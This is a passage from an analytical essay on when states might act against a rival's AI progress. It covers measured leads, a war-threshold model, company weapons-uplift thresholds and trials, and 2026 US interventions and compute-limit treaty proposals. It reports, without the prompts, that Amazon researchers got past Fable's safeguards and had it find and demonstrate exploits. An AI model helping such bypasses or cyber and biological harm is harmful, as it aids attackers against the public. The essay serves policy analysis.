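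Outsiders usually measure a gap instead by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's best model today. In the example, the rival has made 12 months' progress after a year. The leader started six months ahead and moved twice as fast, so it reached that point in month 3. Outsiders would report a nine-month gap, even though the rival needs 18 months of work to reach the leader's current level.

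This measured gap does not change for the first six months, however fast the leader is going, because the rival is still repeating work the leader did before it sped up.

| Months since the speed-up | Real lead at double pace | Measured gap at double pace | Real lead at ten times the pace | Measured gap at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 33 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
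| 12 | 18 | 9 | 114 | 11.4 |

A laboratory that automated its research and made progress ten times as fast would be five years ahead after six months, but a comparison of dates would still show a gap of six months.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025. They meant this figure as a rough description of the period since 2022. It is a poor guide to the gap at the end of 2026, because at least one American company may have doubled its pace in the meantime.

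Because the gap is short, they questioned whether superintelligence would lead to world domination. If AI keeps improving without a sudden jump, no country would necessarily gain a large lead. China could also very likely steal the weights of an American model, and nuclear powers could probably harden their weapons well enough to keep a deterrent. A commenter on the article agreed that a small gap gives states less reason to attack each other, but argued that a short gap in time can become a large gap in capability once AI research accelerates, which the table supports.

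Theft would help the rival more than the table indicates. A state that stole the leader's newest model in month 12 would erase the 18-month lead, and it could use the model to speed up its own research as far as its chips allowed. If it could not speed up, the leader would be ahead again by six months after half a year, and the state would have to steal another model to catch up.

### When months become military power

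Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual reasoning, which is that large groups of AI systems speed up technical progress and economic growth, and superiority in both leads to military superiority. How long that last step takes depends on the weapon.

Pimpale's case rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each extra weapon the other side builds. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender is at a disadvantage, but if the interceptor costs $100,000, the defender has the advantage. Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A tenfold drop would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold drop.

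Even a tenfold fall in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's evidence. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration account for about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest goes to production, which includes welding, assembly, materials and some office work. Pimpale expects components to become much cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

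An AI lead could matter sooner where a weapon's value depends on staying ahead of someone else's sensors. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if undersea sensing improved ten times faster, given how long submarines stay in service. A submarine designed to stay hidden despite 40 years of expected progress in sensors would lose that margin in four years, which is less time than it takes to design and build a new class.

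The attacker would still have to build and launch tens of thousands of interceptors and a dense network of radar satellites. Launching them would take years, and other countries would see it happening. A state that missed the AI lead would therefore get a second warning, and it could respond with more missiles, attacks on satellites or a treaty. But Pimpale thinks it would be too late to deal with the AI lead itself. Once the lead is large, sabotaging the leader's training runs no longer works, because the leader has already trained the AI systems it needs.

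*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence survived the Cold War because progress was slow enough for each side to protect its weapons in time. If AI advanced weapons research by decades in a short time, the second warning might also come too late, but only if factories and launch sites sped up along with the research.

### Whether a lead alone justifies prevention

The case for acting against a rival's lead depends on the kind of advantage it brings. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a state that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits are gradual, because it would lose more from a war than from falling somewhat further behind. But if the benefits are abrupt and decisive, it could lose everything by waiting. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who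 thinks that in an intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

Patell and Guest's model gives the weaker state's choice a simple form. War costs it *c*, domination by the leader would cost it *V*, and *p* is the chance that the leader will dominate it if nobody interferes. War is the better choice if

*p × V > c*

If domination is ten times as bad as war, a lead that creates more than a 10% chance of domination could justify attacking a project that has harmed nobody.

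The model makes two assumptions that favour war. The first is that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, so *p* is only the chance that the leader will use that advantage. If the weaker state thinks there is an even chance that the leader will gain the advantage, and an even chance that it would then use it, *p* falls from 50% to 25%. The second assumption is that war ends the leader's bid. If an attack has only an even chance of stopping the project, *p* has to be twice as high to justify attacking.

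A government's beliefs about *V* also matter. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM depends on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.

Public statements from the leading country can encourage that belief. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations and that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare, expect countries to take high-risk steps to preserve their nuclear deterrents.

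Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would go as far as war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. But Rendall and colleagues also think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could clearly see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival country.

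Two episodes from the early nuclear age show how hard it is to act on a changing lead. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should use this monopoly while it lasted to press the Soviet Union, under threat of war, to accept international control of atomic weapons. At times he seemed willing to accept the war. In 1948 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so a government that had planned around the CIA's date would have had almost four years less than it expected. Russell wanted the leading state to threaten war, whereas under MAIM the state that is behind is expected to attack.

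In the early 1960s, American officials considered covert action and air strikes against China's nuclear facilities. President Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in helping. Some State Department analysts argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and that an attack might only delay China's programme. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike in September 1964. A few weeks earlier, intelligence analysts had recognised the test site in satellite photographs but judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October.

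In both cases the analysts knew which event to watch for but got its date wrong. An AI lead has no event equivalent to the first test to watch for.

### Why a lead is seen late

Suppose that a lead of 36 months would be decisive. By the lead formula, a project that starts six months ahead reaches that lead after 100 months if it moves 1.3 times as fast as its rival, after 30 months at twice the pace and after 15 months at three times the pace. In all three cases, the rival state that needed 163 days to learn of Anthropic's acceleration, decide and act would do so well before the lead became decisive. At ten times the pace, the lead becomes decisive after about 100 days, about two months before the state acts.

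Those deadlines assume a figure of 36 months, which nobody knows to be correct. The state must also know how fast both projects are advancing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

Developers may also keep their best models private. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Twelve mentioned that releasing a model would help competitors, and ten that serving customers uses computing power the company needs for research. Both reasons get stronger as a model gets better at research, so the public record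 would be least informative when the lead was growing fastest. Other interviewees expected that companies would have to release their models to earn revenue.

Benchmarks of released models therefore lag behind the actual competition, as they did with Anthropic's speed-up. Military effects are even harder to observe. A navy that had learned to track every enemy submarine would have good reason to keep this secret, and the other side might find out only when its submarines were attacked. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that secret cyberattacks could leave a state entering a crisis unaware that its systems no longer worked.

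Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. This is a strong objection to using a lead as a red line. But a frightened government might still attack, because knowing very little can make *p* high.

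### How a leader could show restraint

Patell and Guest look for ways to lower *p* without giving up the lead. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive advantage.

A leader's promise not to dominate its rivals is weak evidence on its own, because a leader that planned to dominate them would make the same promise to avoid an attack. Making a large sacrifice in advance doesn't help either. In the paper's model, an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding war than a peaceful one, so it would sacrifice at least as much to look peaceful. To be credible, the promise needs a penalty that applies only if the leader breaks its word and is at least as large as what the leader would gain from domination.

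Such a penalty is hard to find for two reasons. First, a decisive advantage would shrink it. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and other countries might no longer be able to impose it. Second, governments change, so a rival may believe the current president and still fear the next one. It may also fear what the current president would do with so much power.

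The United States could start with modest steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Patell and Guest think that no single step would be enough but that several together might be. Some steps could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead other countries to think that such weapons were on the way.

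Their more speculative ideas would take the choice partly out of the leader's hands:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
- **Active shields.** Weapons would contain locks that let them fire only in response to an attack, or only outside a rival's territory.
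- **Automatic degradation.** Evidence of an American first strike would trigger the shutdown of important American assets, such as the power supply to military datacentres.

Each measure has to work against a state with the world's best AI. That state might take its chips back by force, make a lock falsely detect an attack, or secretly build weapons without locks. Rivals would need to inspect its arsenal and its datacentres to rule this out, and inspectors might learn how to build better AI. Patell and Guest say the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

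They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure. A little reassurance may be enough to keep war from looking worthwhile to a government that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would use it. If the government puts each of the three at 50%, *p* is 12.5%. Lowering the last to 30% brings *p* down to 7.5%. That is enough to prevent war if domination is ten times as bad as war, because the threshold is then 10%.

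Restraint might also need to last only until the rival catches up. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could get escrowed assets back a fixed time after its AI reached an agreed level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or improve their own AI in relative safety. By the lead formula, improving their own AI would let them catch up only if the leader slowed down or the rivals sped up. A project that is 18 months ahead and still moving twice as fast as its rival adds 12 months to its lead in every year of promised restraint.

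## Help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons

An AI model can help someone cause mass harm long before its developer has a decisive lead. Uplift is the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system, compared with other available tools. A developer can test a single model for uplift before release, as with replication. But the result also depends on how well the person would have done without the model, which is often harder to establish.

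Uplift is easiest to express as a ratio:

*uplift = chance of success with the AI system ÷ chance of success without it*

A government cannot judge the danger from the ratio alone. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 untrained people each have a 0.1% chance of making a certain weapon, and ten specialists each have a 20% chance. On average, one untrained person and two specialists succeed. If an AI system triples the untrained people's chances and multiplies the specialists' by 1.5, an average of three people in each group succeed. The untrained people account for two of the three extra weapons, although a specialist's weapon might do far more damage.

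Companies' criteria specify whom a model would have to help. They also distinguish existing weapons, which may already have a vaccine or antidote, from new ones that might get past every defence.

A model's effect also depends on how much of the work it helps with. Suppose a project has five steps and a person has a 50% chance of completing each, so the overall chance of success is about 3%. A model that makes one step certain only doubles the overall chance. A model that raises every step to 70% increases it more than fivefold, to 17%. But if the person has a 1% chance at one step and the model cannot help with it, the overall chance cannot exceed 1%, however much the model helps with the other steps.

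### Where three companies draw the line

The table compares Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and use it | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
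| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces scarce world-class expertise, so that a well-funded team can design and use a new weapon | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without people | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
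| Point of comparison | The best AI models of 2023, for new weapons | The tools of 2021, for novices | No generative AI |

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most specific. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon would have to be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. OpenAI's threshold for novices is less specific. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the threshold does not specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Google DeepMind's wording depends on what counts as severe harm, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

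Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on what it is compared with. If each new model makes a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did, no single release looks alarming, but after five releases the novice is 3.7 times as likely to succeed as before the first. All three companies avoid this problem, at least for some thresholds, by comparing with a fixed point in the past.

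Google DeepMind partly brings the problem back when it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It reasons that a release adds little risk if similarly capable, poorly protected models are already public. That may be true of each release on its own, but it means that the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone else.

In 2025, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended thresholds for intolerable risk in eight categories, including weapons, cyberattack, deception, discrimination and economic disruption. The group wanted companies to set "good, not perfect" thresholds before harm occurred, leave a margin of safety, and distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk by comparing them with a stated base case. This is sensible advice for a company deciding what to fix before a release. But the list is too broad to use as grounds for stopping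 a project by force, since no government would sabotage a foreign laboratory because its model discriminated against job applicants.

### How evaluators measure uplift

The cheapest way to test a model is to give it questions that specialists find hard. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the test. This shows that the model has knowledge a novice would lack, but not that the novice would know what to ask or have the manual skill to carry out the answer.

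Evaluators can also give a model tools and let it work on a task by itself. This suits cyberattacks, which are carried out entirely on computers and can be tested on a practice network. The model may not need a human partner, so the evaluator measures what it can do as an attacker rather than how much it helps a person. In biology, automated tests can cover planning and design but usually not laboratory work.

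The most direct evidence comes from controlled trials, in which researchers randomly give some people an AI system and others only ordinary tools such as internet search. Anthropic ran one such trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring biological weapons. Plans from the group without AI scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for the group with Opus 4. With so few people, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

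*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found an even larger effect on biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Expert scores were available for four of the task sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help available.

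The strongest laboratory trial found much less benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on harmless tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%).

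The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Small gains can also compound. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each of five independent steps, completing all five would be more than five times as likely. Most novices would still fail, but the increase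 would matter a great deal to a government worried about rare successes.

These trials suggest that AI helps novices much more with planning than with bench work. They may overstate or understate the risk from real attackers. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid the police and use the weapon, none of which the laboratory trial tested. But a determined group could spend years on the work, recruit someone with experience and learn to use the models better than the volunteers did. The models have also improved a lot since the summer of 2025.

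Translating test scores into expected casualties requires further guesswork. Google DeepMind built attack scenarios for its Gemini 3 Pro model using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement. It called the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. More trials would improve the estimate of uplift, but they would not show how many people want to carry out such an attack.

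### Safeguards for models that might have crossed

Companies have often acted without deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4, so it applied stronger safeguards and said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar approach with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

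The same thing happened with cyberattacks in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, isolated the test environments, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It acted within days of getting the evidence, far faster than Anthropic did in declaring its acceleration. A model of the same name, GPT-6.2 Astra, is now publicly available.

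Precaution makes sense when safeguards cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. As in Patell and Guest's model of war, a measure is worth taking if the chance of danger times the harm it would prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose a measure would prevent a harm of 100. A company should install a filter that costs 1 if the chance of danger exceeds 1%, but an attack on the laboratory that costs 50 is worth it only if the chance exceeds 50%. At a 10% chance, the filter is clearly justified and the attack is not.

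A company's announcement that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability is therefore a good reason to add safeguards, but not a good reason for sabotage. A foreign government that treated such announcements as proof that the ability exists would often attack harmless projects. Companies would also learn to stop making the announcements, or to stop running the tests that lead to them.

Precaution also makes the line less informative. If evaluators can't tell whether several models have crossed it, companies will treat them all alike, including some well below it. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Anthropic's current policy recommends a strong safety argument, which doesn't require an exact score but leaves more to the reader's judgement.

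### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government intervened against a released model in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past some of Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, first raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, and that it was unclear whether the White House had asked for the test. In a later article, Fortune (2026) adds that Jassy spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that day and told him he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

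Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. the next day. The order cited national security and barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official as saying that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive that the goal was to take the models offline.

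*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports a broader worry that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might misuse advanced models. The specific evidence was much narrower. Anthropic says the letter gave no details, and that officials had described only a method of getting Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

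Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. On that evidence, the Amazon prompts gave an attacker no more help than tools already on the market. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

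The result does not fully answer the government's concern. Officials knew that the model underneath Fable was exceptionally good at hacking, and a minor failure in the safeguards could be a sign that someone would soon find a major one. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official saying that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

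Anthropic engineers spent the next weeks working with officials in Washington. The official who spoke to Axios said that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, found the first changes inadequate. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July.

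The government acted very fast by the response-window test, three days after the release and about one day after Jassy's warning. But the new information was about Fable's safeguards, which a company can repair without destroying the model. Officials had not just discovered a dangerous ability, since Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing those safeguards with the US government and others.

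Acting quickly also depended on Anthropic keeping the model's weights on servers it controlled. The law firm Paul Weiss warns that action after release will not always work, particularly with open-source models.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the government restricted an OpenAI model before its general release. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, according to Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer the model only to organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent.

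Officials gave a much less specific reason than they had for Fable. On 13 June, Axios had quoted an official as saying that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, to make sure that the national security agencies were sufficiently protected. The official also said that other models did not yet reach that level. The government has not published its evidence for moving GPT-5.6 into this category.

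CAISI tested the model with the help of technical experts whom OpenAI sent to Washington. The government had lifted the limits by 8 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), no more than 12 days after OpenAI confirmed them. The delay before the government acted can't be measured because no date of discovery is known. But the government acted before general release, so most potential attackers had no access during the tests.

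OpenAI later wrote that it had rated a model in the series, GPT-5.6-Sol, as High rather than Critical for cyberattack. Its policy allowed it to release such a model with adequate safeguards. The government therefore intervened at a lower level than OpenAI's threshold for restricting development.

The wider problem was the lack of a stable standard. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that officials had neither specific legal authority nor concrete thresholds for an earlier White House intervention over Mythos. The administration later adopted a definition, quoted by the Center for American Progress, of models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This identifies which models to examine, but it ranks them against other models rather than by how dangerous they are. A model that qualifies this year might not qualify next year,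 even though it could do just as much harm.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that restrictions on the best American models would undermine the country's strategy for winning the AI race. Any delay does some harm of this kind, and it also holds back defenders who would use the model to find and fix flaws. But a delay of 12 days, during which the government can test a model and selected organisations can use it, is far easier to justify than an indefinite ban or an attack.

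### The request to pause cryptography research

The third intervention targeted a line of research. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly reported these to the US government. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

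*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in private talks in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

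The administration asked the three companies to pause, and all three did, according to a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first.

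The government had better evidence in this case than in the other two, because the information came from the people who made the discoveries. But outsiders cannot judge how serious the findings are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two official notices of 2 December. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, three agencies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but some time away.

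The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't calculate how long the government took. Anthropic's pause in October came between perhaps only weeks and about four months after the first reports, depending on when in the summer they came. The public warning came on 2 December, at least two months after the end of summer. That delay may have been deliberate, since publishing a weakness before people can replace the affected systems helps attackers.

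A pause protects secrets only while others are behind. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. By those figures, the pause could have used up about two-thirds of the lead in this kind of research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, also argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

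OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless thought the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. There is a reasonable case for a short pause if the companies and the government use it to move important systems to safer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. A ban on research would be much harder to justify, because defenders would know less about a flaw that still exists.

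### Restricting access or stopping the project

Weapons uplift is a more practical trigger than a decisive lead because, before a model is released, its developer can test for uplift and a government agency can repeat the tests. After the June order, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Tests cannot prove that a model is safe, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

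The harm usually comes through users, so the natural remedy is to limit what they can do. Accordingly, when a model reaches a threshold for weapons or cyberattack, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development. It separately protects the model's weights against theft. OpenAI goes further and requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical level.

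*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse is relatively manageable for models that stay on company servers, because someone will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is more convincing for hacking, where attackers often start with minor targets, than for biology, where the first successful misuse could be an epidemic that withdrawing the model would not stop.

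Sabotaging the laboratory would still be a poor remedy. As with replicators, it would not remove public copies, and anyone who wanted to keep a closed model away from terrorists would usually do better to demand stronger safeguards. The case for force would be stronger if a government knew that a laboratory was preparing a biological attack and would not stop, but the evidence for that would be the laboratory's plans and materials rather than its model's test score.

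States would find it easier to agree on biology than on hacking. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans biological weapons, and an epidemic could spread back to the country that started it. Hacking and code-breaking, however, are ordinary work for intelligence agencies. The NSA asked companies to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption, but also sought to be the first to see any they found. A rival government could not tell from this whether the NSA meant to fix the weaknesses or exploit them first.

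## Computing power as an earlier and more visible line

A test for weapons uplift or replication needs a finished model, and by then it may be too late to undo the work. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. A government that waits for a dangerous model therefore has to watch every small cluster able to run it, while one that acts earlier only has to watch the large clusters able to train it.

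Developers can calculate how many operations a training run will use before it starts, but nobody can reliably predict what the resulting model will be able to do. A limit on chips also comes closer to meeting Abecassis's conditions for a red line than a limit on ability does, because a rival can count chips and state clearly how many are too many.

### From a moratorium to a draft treaty

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. Governments would shut down all large clusters of AI chips and all large training runs, with no exception for armed forces. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient, and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, they would be willing to destroy it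 by airstrike as a last resort. Yudkowsky thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, though he did not propose using nuclear weapons.

He did not say how high the cap should be or how many chips made a large cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives figures in a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Scher, Abecassis and their co-author Barnett work at MIRI. The draft measures training in operations (single steps of arithmetic) and clusters in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip.

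| What the draft limits | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | More than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| AI chips in one place or one network | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored sites |

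The ceiling of 10^24 is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ceiling by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they wanted a buffer in case algorithms improve. The cluster limit would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

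Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared site. Inspectors there could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.

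A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the call. But the treaty's executive council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection in its own territory.

Article XII, on "protective actions", lets any member act without such approval if there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The permitted measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, come after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other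 members agree not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

The definitions link the computing limits to an attack by providing that unauthorised AI development beyond those limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A state that finds a secret training run of 2 × 10^24 operations would therefore not have to show that the model could hurt anyone. The article also applies to countries that never signed and to those that withdraw. Scher and colleagues describe such action as pre-emptive self-defence, but by Gray's definitions it is prevention.

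### Five years or seven hours

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses. If a training run achieves about 40% of that, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

*training time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)*

At this rate, 16 chips need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while 100,000 chips need about seven hours. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which shortens the times to two years for 16 chips and just under three hours for 100,000.

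The table also shows the time to reach 10^27 operations, the level at which two other proposals would ban training. The last column describes what satellite images would show if the owner made no effort to hide the site.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Unmistakable |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Unusually large cooling equipment for the building |
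| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Could be a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 790 years | Could be a shipping container |
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | Nothing distinctive |

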